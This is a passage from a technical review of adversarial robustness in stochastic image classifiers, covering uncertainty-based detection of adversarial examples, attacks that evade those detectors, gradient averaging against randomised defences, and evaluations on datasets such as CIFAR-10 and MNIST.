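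Sampling several responses from an ordinary language model is a different procedure, because the randomness is in selecting words from the model's output probabilities. Responses can therefore differ because a question has many good answers. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) warns that such methods often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty and require repeated runs of a large model.

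### When are the extra draws worthwhile?

Disagreement is most likely to be informative if training can make the draws agree where there are data but cannot remove their differences elsewhere. A fixed prior network is one way to arrange this, and separately trained ensemble members often behave similarly. Noise of a fixed scale keeps the draws different away from the data, but more data need not bring them together. If W_r is trained freely, training can make the draws agree near the data, but it can also remove the noise everywhere else. Even with a prior network, the designer has to tune the network's scale on labelled data, preferably including the kinds of shift the classifier will face in use.

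A temperature-scaled softmax is the sensible starting point for estimating confidence in a single prediction on images like the training data, since it needs only one run and the epinet did not improve on the plain softmax in the ImageNet tests. An ensemble gave a clearly better log-loss than the epinet on CIFAR-100, so it is preferable when the extra computation is acceptable. The case for an epinet is stronger when the base network is too large to copy, or when a decision depends on several predictions at once, such as choosing which examples to label.

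A direct check is to rank held-out labelled images once by disagreement and once by softmax confidence, then count the errors in the most doubtful tenth of each list. If the disagreement list has no more errors there than the softmax list, the extra draws are no better than softmax confidence at flagging likely errors.

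## Can disagreement between draws expose adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is designed to cause an error, so a warning signal that works for ordinary errors may fail on it. Disagreement between draws might still expose it. Natural photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and an attack may push an image outside that part, where training did little to make the draws agree. A system could then answer only when the draws agree and reject the other images, for example by passing them to a person.

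Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built such a detector with Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the network T times and computes

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t‖² − ‖p̄‖²,

where p_t is the softmax output of draw t, p̄ is the mean output, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared entries of p. U is the variance of the output across draws, added up over the classes. If half the draws give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The detector rejects an image when U exceeds a threshold τ.

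Mutual information can replace U. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that the variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, so the two usually rise and fall together. In the example, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 with natural logarithms, which is close to the U of 0.32.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

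A lower threshold catches more adversarial images but also rejects more clean ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are adversarial. If a low threshold rejects 90% of the adversarial images and 5% of the clean ones, the detector stops 9 attacks but also rejects about 50 clean images, so most rejections are false alarms. If a higher threshold rejects 60% of the adversarial images and 1% of the clean ones, the detector rejects only about 10 clean images but misses 4 attacks.

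A single accuracy figure hides the trade-off between catching attacks and rejecting clean images. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%. A useless detector that catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean images has the same accuracy. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting both error rates, and at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean images are rejected. Many studies instead report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random harmless one.

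### Early detectors

Feinman and colleagues attacked only images that their networks had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised U for 83% of the images. When the attack continued well past that point, it raised U for only 4%. This is probably because stopping early leaves the image close to a decision boundary, where dropout can easily change the label, while continuing moves it far inside the wrong class's region.

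Feinman and colleagues combined U with a second measure, which estimates how densely training examples surround an image in the network's last hidden layer. The density fell for 99% of the images from the longer attack. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 86% on CIFAR-10 across all attacks, but this figure is little evidence of how well disagreement works alone.

Smith and Gal tested a network that distinguished cats from dogs, with dropout just before the final layer and 20 draws per image. Against one iterative attack, mutual information, which measures disagreement between draws, had an AUROC of 0.73. Total entropy had an AUROC of only 0.07, meaning that the adversarial image had lower entropy than the clean one in 93% of pairs. They also pointed out that any detector based on disagreement is limited because mutual information can never exceed total entropy. An attack that makes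 the average output confident therefore also makes the disagreement small. If the average output gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, the disagreement is at most 0.08 bits.

Smith and Gal did not find dropout alone a convincing defence. When they mapped its uncertainty over computer-generated digits, they found "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless shapes. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes.

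Even the AUROC of 0.73 was probably too high. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found three errors:

- The network normalised its activations using statistics of the images it was processing together. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through separately, so these statistics could help to tell the groups apart.
- The code clipped noisy images from a 0–255 scale to the range 0–1, which made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. They counted as harmless images, so this flattered the detector.
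- The attack applied softmax twice, which weakened it. With two classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images worked no better than rejecting images at random, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reduce false alarms by choosing which units to drop. Their detector keeps hidden unit i with probability πᵢ and divides its activation aᵢ by πᵢ, so that the average stays the same. The variance this adds is

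aᵢ² (1/πᵢ − 1).

For each image, the detector sets the probabilities to minimise the sum of these terms, with the number of samples from the layer fixed. Units with large activations therefore stay on more often. Sheikholeslami and colleagues expected this to reduce disagreement more on clean images than on adversarial ones, but had only experimental support for it.

The AUROC was 76.0% against a mixture of seven attack settings on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.7% for ordinary dropout. On cats and dogs, the figures were 70.4% and 66.1%. Ordinary dropout did better against one of the iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, with 69.6% compared with 67.0%. These scores are modest, given that the attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

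### Attacks that aim for agreement

An attacker who knows about the detector can include low disagreement among the aims of the attack:

max over δ in S of L(p̄(x + δ), y) − λU(x + δ),

where λ sets how much agreement matters relative to a wrong label. U has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so the usual methods apply. The attacker doesn't need the defender's draws, because with many draws each, both sides' estimates of U approach the same value. The two aims are also compatible, since U is zero if every draw gives the same wrong output.

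Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried an attack of this kind, using gradients averaged over 50 draws. Adding the variance term lowered the attack's success rate against all their detectors. But the attack took only one step, which makes it a weak test when the attacker has two aims.

Carlini and Wagner had already run much harder tests on the dropout detector, one of ten detectors they took from seven papers. With 30 draws, it caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST digits, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They then used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. When this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector still caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

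Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by treating "adversarial" as an extra class and attacking the classifier and detector as one network. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They traced the failure to the way the uncertainty measure U is calculated from softmax outputs, which vary over several orders of magnitude and made gradient descent work badly. They then removed U from the objective, sampled several dropout patterns, treated each as a fixed network, and minimised the sum of the networks' attack losses. An image that gets the same wrong label under many sampled patterns will probably get it under new ones too, so the draws agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

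The detector did force the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The average change, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was becoming noticeable. On CIFAR-10 it grew fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible. (Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives 1.74.) Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They reasoned that the attacker has to fool many dropout patterns at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network whose weights are unknown.

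A theoretical result that Florian Tramèr published in 2022 also gives reason for caution about detectors. Suppose a detector accepts every natural image, and every altered image within distance ε is either rejected or correctly labelled. Given an image altered by up to ε/2, one could search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that distance. Any accepted image found this way lies within ε of the original, so its label is correct. A reliable detector could therefore be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large, although the search may take an impractical amount of computation. Feng and colleagues conclude that claims of reliable detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

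### Bayesian networks under attack

Dropout is a crude approximation to Bayesian inference, so better inference might give a better detector. Feng and colleagues tested this using four kinds of network with random weights. One used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. Another used dropout, and the other two used forms of variational inference, which approximates the exact posterior with a simpler distribution.

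Feng and colleagues first checked the claim that such networks are robust without any detector. Two earlier papers by Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had reported 97% robust accuracy on MNIST for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. After Feng and colleagues fixed a double softmax and numerical problems that had set many gradients to zero, robust accuracy was 2%. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, with 40 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255, the three Bayesian methods that could handle the dataset had robust accuracy between 4% and 5%, and an ordinary network had 5%.

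The detection test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The score is the accuracy on the images left after rejecting the most uncertain ones, averaged over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. If the network gets all clean images right and all adversarial ones wrong, a perfect detector scores about 85%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores about 15%. The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5% for the best and worst cases, which treats the accuracy curves as straight lines. The last column of the table is for an attack that uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to reduce the total entropy.

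| Network and dataset | One-step attack | PGD on the label | PGD on label, then uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Fashion-MNIST | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Dropout, Fashion-MNIST | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Function-space variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

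All of these detectors look useful against the one-step attack. Against PGD, most reject clean images before adversarial ones, even when the attacker tries only to change the predicted label. Extra attack steps that target the uncertainty usually make detection slightly worse.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an exception on MNIST, where it stays above 50% under the strongest of these attacks. Better inference may therefore preserve some of the signal. But the network had only about 100,000 parameters, the same method fell below 50% on Fashion-MNIST, and it required too much computation for Feng and colleagues to run on larger networks.

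### Rejection combined with adversarial training

None of those networks had adversarial training. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, by Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues, combines adversarial training with noise inside the network and rejects images on which the draws are inconsistent. Most of an 18-layer network serves as an encoder, which computes 512 means and 512 noise scales from the image, as described earlier. In the main experiments, only one layer came after the noise. Adding a second layer raised robust accuracy by about half a percentage point.

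Each training batch involves two updates. The first uses images altered by ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, plus an extra step that perturbs the weights to increase the loss. Besides cross-entropy, it has three penalties, all KL divergences:

- The first keeps the encoder's distribution for the clean image close to a standard Gaussian, with a weight of 0.01.
- The second keeps the encoder's distributions for the clean and altered images close to each other, with a weight of 1.
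- The third keeps the altered image's output with noise close to its output without noise, with a weight of 0.1.

The second update uses clean images, with cross-entropy, the Gaussian penalty and a penalty with weight 1 on differences between outputs with and without noise. The training attack uses the same noise draw as the loss it is meant to increase, so the adversarial loss does little to keep the noise from collapsing, but the Gaussian penalty counteracts this. The penalty on output differences makes draws agree on altered images too, so the training does not directly make them disagree on attacked images.

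At test time, Addepalli and colleagues doubled the noise scale and took a majority vote over 100 draws. On CIFAR-10, the system rejected an image unless at least 33 draws gave the winning label. They chose this threshold using the test images themselves, so that at most 10% of the clean ones would be correctly classified but rejected, and they set the thresholds for the comparison methods the same way. The 100 draws added only 2% to the computation when run in parallel, because the encoder runs once.

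For each dataset, the table compares this classifier with the adversarially trained deterministic network that did best after rejection. The deterministic networks reject images with low softmax confidence. Each robust figure is the worst result over six 100-step attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Robust accuracy after rejection is a/(a + b), where a is the share of images that are accepted and correct under every attack, and b is the share that are accepted and wrong under at least one.

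| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Clean, after rejection | Robust accuracy | Robust, after rejection | Accepted and wrong (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deterministic | 80.6% | 89.1% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, stochastic | 77.7% | 89.6% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-100, deterministic | 56.1% | 74.3% | 25.4% | 26.1% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100, stochastic | 47.5% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 51.5% |

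On CIFAR-10, the stochastic classifier's robust accuracy after rejection was three points higher than the best deterministic network's. About two of those points came from doubling the noise and voting, since the same network reached 54.1% with the original noise scale and an ordinary confidence threshold. But an attacker could get a wrong answer accepted for a third of all images. The share of images that the stochastic classifier accepted and classified correctly under every attack was 43.2%, slightly below the deterministic network's 44.1%.

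The system also rejects many clean (unattacked) images. When the threshold used the full 10% allowance, the system accepted and correctly labelled 67.7% of clean images. These made up 89.6% of the clean images it accepted, so it must have accepted about 76% of all clean images and rejected about 24%. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of 21% for the deterministic network.

Addepalli and colleagues tested whether the noise was merely disrupting the attacks. Averaging the gradient over 10, 50 or 100 draws did not make PGD stronger. Robust accuracy without rejection was 54.0% under plain PGD and between 54.4% and 54.6% under the averaged versions. This suggests that single-draw gradients were reliable enough, but they tried averaging only with plain PGD, which was already weaker than the six attacks combined.

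Another attack, similar to Carlini and Wagner's, pushed all 100 draws towards the same wrong class. It was less effective than plain PGD, leaving robust accuracy after rejection at 84%, compared with 67% under PGD. But it targeted a random wrong class for each image instead of the easiest one, so the result does not show how well the detector would withstand a better attack on the vote.

### Attacks on the confidence estimate

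An attacker may change a network's confidence without changing the label it predicts. Suppose a system rejects every image with a confidence below 0.8. If the attacker lowers the confidence in a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.7, the system rejects it needlessly. If the attacker raises the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.95, the system accepts it. Neither change affects accuracy before rejection, so a test of robust accuracy would miss both. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv that makes both changes, against ordinary networks and Monte Carlo dropout. The attacker needs the true labels to know which answers are wrong.

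Addepalli and colleagues tested the first kind on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using an attack that raised the entropy of the output while keeping the correct label likely. Accuracy before rejection was 77.6%, almost the same as on unaltered images, but the system rejected 33% of images instead of roughly 24%. When the attack raised entropy without regard to the label, the rejection rate reached 51%. The same study tested a deterministic detector that Stutz and colleagues had trained to give low confidence to adversarial images, and it was far easier to trigger. Attacks could make it reject every image. At a stricter setting meant to spare clean images, random noise of 1/255 per pixel value made it reject 79%.

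Attackers can also make unfamiliar images look familiar to the network. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, for which any answer from the network is wrong, and altered only the house numbers, to make the network less uncertain about them. With dropout, the average accuracy over all rejection rates fell from 78% to 15%, so the system rejected nearly all the genuine CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better when they mixed MNIST digits with pictures of clothing, but its average accuracy still fell from 84% to 47%, slightly below the result of random rejection.

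## Why would an unknown random input hinder an attacker?

An attacker who cannot see the classifier's random draws has to prepare the altered image using other draws. The attacker's set of draws, A, and the set the classifier uses to answer, I, come from the same distribution, but averaging the network's output over A and over I gives slightly different functions, with different gradients and decision boundaries. A change to the image that crosses the boundary for A may fall short of the boundary for I, or even lead away from it.

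*Block Switching* (2020), which proposes a network that switches between blocks at random, distinguishes two effects of this mismatch. An image that fools the network under one random draw may not fool it under the next. The gradient that guides the attacker is also a random sample, so it may not point in the most promising direction.

An appended random input r does not change the attack direction if it enters at the last layer of a two-class network. The margin is then a(x) + w·r, where a(x) depends only on the image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is the same for every draw of r. If nonlinear layers follow the random input, r can switch units on or off, so different draws can give different gradients.

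### When does an attack carry over to new draws?

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when a change δ computed on A fails to fool the classifier on I. They start with classifiers whose scores are linear functions of the image, and assume that both sets of draws give the original image the correct label. For a wrong class c, let m be the margin by which the correct class leads c, averaged over the draws in I. Let g be the gradient that lowers this margin fastest, and α the angle between g and δ. The attack lowers the margin by ‖g‖·‖δ‖·cos α, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. When cos α is positive, the correct class therefore stays ahead of c exactly if

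‖δ‖ < m / (‖g‖ cos α).

If cos α is zero or negative, no change in this direction can put c ahead, however large. The attack fails if the correct class stays ahead of every wrong one.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 2. An attacker who moves straight along the gradient needs a change of length 0.5. If the attacker moves at 60 degrees to the gradient, the cosine is 0.5 and the required length doubles to 1. With a cosine of 0.1, it is 5. A large margin and a short gradient protect any classifier, but the angle can protect only a stochastic one, because an attacker can compute the right direction for a deterministic network.

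For classifiers that are not linear, the analysis needs a limit L on how fast the gradient of the margin can change as the image moves. The margin can then fall below its straight-line prediction by at most (L/2)‖δ‖², so the attack certainly fails if

‖δ‖ · (‖g‖ cos α + (L/2)‖δ‖) < m

for every wrong class. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may also fail when it does not hold. (Däubener and Fischer define L for each class's score. The margin is a difference of two scores, so with their definition the term containing L should be twice as large.)

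They checked both conditions on 100 Fashion-MNIST images, using a Bayesian network trained on noisy copies of the images. This training guarantees that L is at most 20. For small changes, the linear condition predicted the robust accuracy well. The condition for smooth classifiers soon covered almost no images. With L = 20 and a change of length 0.5, its extra term is 5, about ten times the average gradient length of 0.52 that they measured for a Bayesian network of this design.

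### The averaged-gradient attack

The attacker can respond by sampling S values of r and averaging the gradients:

ĝ = (1/S) Σₛ ∇ₓ L(f(x, rₛ), y),

where L is again the loss. PGD then takes its usual step using ĝ, and samples new values for the next step. The literature calls this expectation over transformation, or EOT, because the original version averaged over random transformations of the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applies it to randomised classifiers in general, and *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) writes it for noise injected inside a network, the case closest to an appended r.

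The method works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. The attacker needs to know the weights and the distribution of r, but not the value of r that the network will use to classify the image. If r enters at a late layer, the attacker saves as much computation as the defender does, because the attacker can average the gradients at h and backpropagate the result to the pixels in a single pass.

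How many draws the attacker needs depends on how noisy the gradients are. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values and the mean gradient has length 1, so that a typical entry is about 0.03. In each draw, every entry also carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in one draw has a total length of about √(1,000 × 0.01), or 3.2, and is almost at right angles to the mean gradient, as random directions in high dimensions usually are. Averaging over S draws divides the squared length of the noise by S, so the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the mean gradient is about

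1/√(1 + 10/S).

This gives 0.30 for one draw, 0.71 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred. Every draw contains the useful part, but a single draw points mostly in a useless direction.

The attacker can also choose what to average. The formula above averages the losses of separate draws, but a classifier that uses mean softmax averages its outputs first. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared the options on networks that randomly transform the image, for example by rotating or blurring it. The attack was weakest when it averaged the losses, stronger when it computed the loss from the mean softmax output, and stronger still when it used the mean scores before softmax.

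### What happened in experiments

Däubener and Fischer tested three pairs of networks, none of which had an appended random input. On Fashion-MNIST, one pair had random weights in two hidden layers and another added Gaussian noise to the image. The CIFAR-10 pair used dropout. The random-weight pair consisted of a Bayesian network and an "infinite mixture", which has the same design but learns by fitting its averaged output to the labels. In each pair, one network's predictions varied more from draw to draw than the other's. In the random-weight pair, this was the infinite mixture.

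The table shows accuracy with one and with 100 draws of the random input at inference. The attack was a single gradient step, with the gradient averaged over 100 draws and a Euclidean step length of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
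| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout, 30% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout, 60% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The number of inference draws hardly affected robust accuracy. The infinite mixture's robust accuracy rose most with extra draws, but its clean accuracy rose even more. Extra draws bring the classifier's gradient closer to the mean gradient, which reduces the angle and would by itself help the attacker, but they also shorten the gradient by cancelling noise. Däubener and Fischer show that these effects balance, because the expected value of ‖g‖ cos α does not depend on how many draws the classifier uses.

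Using more attack draws lowered the robust accuracy of every network, with diminishing returns. Against the network with the weaker input noise, five draws worked about as well as a hundred. On CIFAR-100, Däubener and Fischer made the last-layer weights of an adversarially trained network random. Its robust accuracy fell from 48.0% with one attack draw to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, while the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and 0.27. The pattern also held for PGD with 100 steps. PGD samples new draws at every step, so it uses 100 different networks even with one draw per step.

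In every pair, the network with more variable predictions was more robust. Däubener and Fischer attribute this mainly to larger angles, but the networks also differed in other ways. The infinite mixture's softmax outputs were often so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanished. Attacking the scores before softmax worked better against the infinite mixture, but not against the Bayesian network, so part of the infinite mixture's advantage came from confident outputs rather than from randomness. The network with 60% dropout had a mean gradient 16% shorter than its partner's, and a shorter gradient would also protect a deterministic network.

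A hundred attack draws may also have been too few for the infinite mixture. With its average gradient length and noise, the formula from the example gives a cosine of about 0.88, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian network. Both estimates are rough because they use averages over many images and treat the noise in different pixels as independent.

### Can more attack draws cancel the effect?

Däubener and Fischer argue that an attacker can reduce the effect of the randomness by drawing more samples, but cannot fully cancel it. Even with unlimited draws, the attacker knows only the mean gradient, while the classifier predicts from a finite sample whose gradient points in a different direction.

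That is correct, but the remaining angle may not protect the classifier. In the example with 1,000 pixel values, suppose the margin is a linear function of the image and equals 0.5 on the original image in every draw. Suppose also that the attacker is allowed a change of length 0.8 and that the classifier decides from a single draw.

| Attack draws | Cosine with mean gradient | Average margin after attack | Draws that give the wrong label |
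|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.95 | −0.26 | over 99.9% |

With 100 attack draws, the cosine between the attack and the gradient of the draw that classifies the image is only 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.29. But that draw's gradient has length 3.3 instead of 1, and multiplying the cosine by the length gives a slope of 0.95, the same as for the averaged classifier. The attack therefore reduces the margin by 0.76, which is enough to succeed almost every time. An attacker who knew the draw could reduce the margin by 2.7.

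The residual angle is thus a disadvantage only in comparison with an attacker who sees the draw. If both sides keep adding draws, A and I give the same function in the end and the angle disappears. Any robustness that remains belongs to the averaged classifier, which is deterministic. (If the margin varied more between draws, some single draws would still be right after the attack, and whether single-draw decisions can gain from this is a matter for the mathematical results discussed later.)

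The defence in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) makes about 1,500 small random updates to an image to remove any attack, then classifies the result. It repeats this process many times and averages the scores. Many images received varying labels with about 10 repetitions but were consistently classified correctly with about 150. Hill and colleagues therefore treat the averaged classifier as the real target, and count an attack as successful only if the error persists with enough repetitions, so that chance errors are not counted.

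If robustness comes from the averaged function, fixing the random numbers should barely reduce it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise every time. Under PGD, the two had the same robust accuracy with about five or more copies. They attribute the robustness of smoothing to combining several predictions, which a deterministic network can also do.

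### A smoother function or a noisier gradient?

Randomness can raise measured robust accuracy by changing the averaged function or by making attacks on it harder to find. If a small change in some direction raises the margin in half the draws of the random input and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is flat in that direction, and no attack on the averaged classifier can gain by moving that way. A smoother function protects against every attack within the size limit. If every draw instead has the same slope plus noise, the averaged function is as steep as before. The attacker only needs more samples to find the slope, so the noise protects only against attackers who stop too early or search badly.

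Sitawarin and colleagues showed how much a noisy gradient can hide. Optimisation theory suggests that after T steps the error of a search with noisy gradients shrinks roughly as

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures the noise. (The result assumes a simpler kind of function than a neural network.) They therefore looked for attacks with less variable gradients. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their network with random transformations classified 89% of clean images correctly and 71% after the standard averaged-gradient attack. Their improved attack left only 6%. It used the mean scores, gave more weight to gradients that carry over between networks, and added momentum, which carries gradients over from earlier steps and so averages across time. Without momentum it left 51%. Against this network even the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas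 ten are usually enough to get close to the best known attack on a deterministic network.

Evaluators can also check whether accuracy is still falling as they add draws. In *DRIFT* (2025), which tests another stochastic defence, increasing the attack from 5 to 20 draws per step lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points at the 8/255 limit. The last ten draws accounted for 6.3 of those points, so the attack had not yet reached its full strength. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports a strong correlation between the variance of the gradient and how well stochastic defences work. We would expect this correlation if much of their measured robustness came from noisy gradients, but a defence that also smooths the function could produce it too.

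Averaging over r does not solve every problem for the attacker. It gives a better gradient at the current image, but the loss may be so jagged that this gradient is a poor guide even a short distance away. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, therefore also average over m randomly shifted copies of the image:

ĝ = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(x + ηᵢ, rⱼ), y),

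where the ηᵢ are small Gaussian shifts and n is the number of draws for each copy. They tried it on their own earlier defence, which adds correlated noise before the last layer. With 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, smoothing reduced its robust accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6%. It also reduced the robust accuracy of a deterministic network with discontinuous activation functions from 48.2% to 30.7%, so a jagged loss does not require randomness.

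Attacks that use no gradients, such as Square, provide another check. Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that increase the loss. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments of Preble and colleagues, stronger noise in the activations helped against gradient attacks. Raising the variance of correlated noise from 0.5 to 2.0 increased robust accuracy from 45% to 55% against a multi-step attack limited to a tenth of the pixel range. Stronger noise did not help in the same way against Square, and weaker noise was sometimes better. This suggests that some of the protection came from disturbing the gradient, but strong noise also lowered clean accuracy, which could hide a real benefit against Square.

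The noisy classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, against which averaging gradients had not strengthened PGD, gave the opposite result. Square was weaker than the gradient attacks, and the classifier's robust accuracy held up under 1,000 attack steps and ten random restarts. Noisy gradients therefore probably do not explain its robustness, but adversarial training may, since the network also had it and it works without randomness. Low noise can also produce these results. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to need a special attack.

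*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists further warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Attacks with no size limit do not reduce accuracy to zero.

Any of these signs suggests that the search has failed rather than that no adversarial example exists. If none of them appears, the gradients may still be unreliable.

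A more drastic test tells the attacker the random draw. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, did this for purification, in which an image generator adds noise to the picture and then removes it before classification. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% under PGD with averaged gradients. It was 23.7% when the attack and the classifier used the same fixed random numbers. Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine and attribute the rest to randomness that masks the gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, give a similar explanation. They found that the loss rises steeply in the attacker's best direction for a known draw but only moderately in the averaged direction, so the classifier avoids the worst attacks even though its loss has not become flat.

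However, the fixed-draw figure measures robustness against an adversary who knows the draw. A classifier that is weak by this measure may still be robust against an oblivious adversary, who never learns the draw. Liu and Wei also cite the low correlation between the averaged attack and the best attack on a fixed draw, which was 0.17, compared with 0.08 between attacks computed on two different draws. But in the example above, an attack with a cosine of only 0.29 to the relevant gradient succeeded almost every time.

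The correlations suggest that the averaged attack could have been stronger. If the attacks behaved like the noisy gradients in the example, a correlation of 0.08 between the attacks from two draws would imply a correlation of √0.08, or about 0.29, between a perfectly averaged attack and the attack from any single draw. The measured correlation was only 0.17. Averaging over more draws would then probably bring robust accuracy below 59.3%, though the estimate does not show by how much.

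## What happens when attackers know the whole network?

Defences that put randomness inside a network have usually looked strong in the papers that proposed them and much weaker when other researchers attacked them. This section assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and the noise distribution but not the random values the network will draw when it classifies the image. The best-known defences date from 2017 to 2021, and most of the tests used CIFAR-10. These defences add noise to activations or weights, drop activations at random, or switch randomly between parts of the network. Some also use adversarial training, which makes a network more robust even without randomness, so the benefit of the noise is only the robustness it adds beyond that training.

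### Noise before every convolution

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added independent Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during both training and use. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others, with pixel values between 0 and 1. To classify an image, they averaged the softmax outputs over 50 random draws of the noise. They did not use adversarial training.

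They tested it with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·g(x′),

where g falls as the correct class loses its lead and c sets how much a wrong label is worth to the attacker compared with a small change. Their version of the attack took the randomness into account. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several values of c. The adversarial training in the third column used one-step attacks.

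| c | No defence | One-step adversarial training | Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 27.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 9.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 34.8% |

These figures are not robust accuracies in the usual sense, because c does not limit the size of the change. An attack that fails at c = 0.03 may succeed at a higher value, and accuracy was still falling steeply at the end of the table. In the same paper, adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than adding noise but took about ten times as long. Rakin and colleagues list accuracies under PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel: 40% for Random Self-Ensemble and 46% for an adversarially trained network of a different design.

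Averaging 50 draws gave about 8 points more accuracy than a single draw when the attack was weak. When the average change to the image had a length above 0.93, averaging was less accurate than a single draw. Liu and colleagues suggest that most draws are wrong at that level, so averaging loses the correct answers that a single draw sometimes gives by luck.

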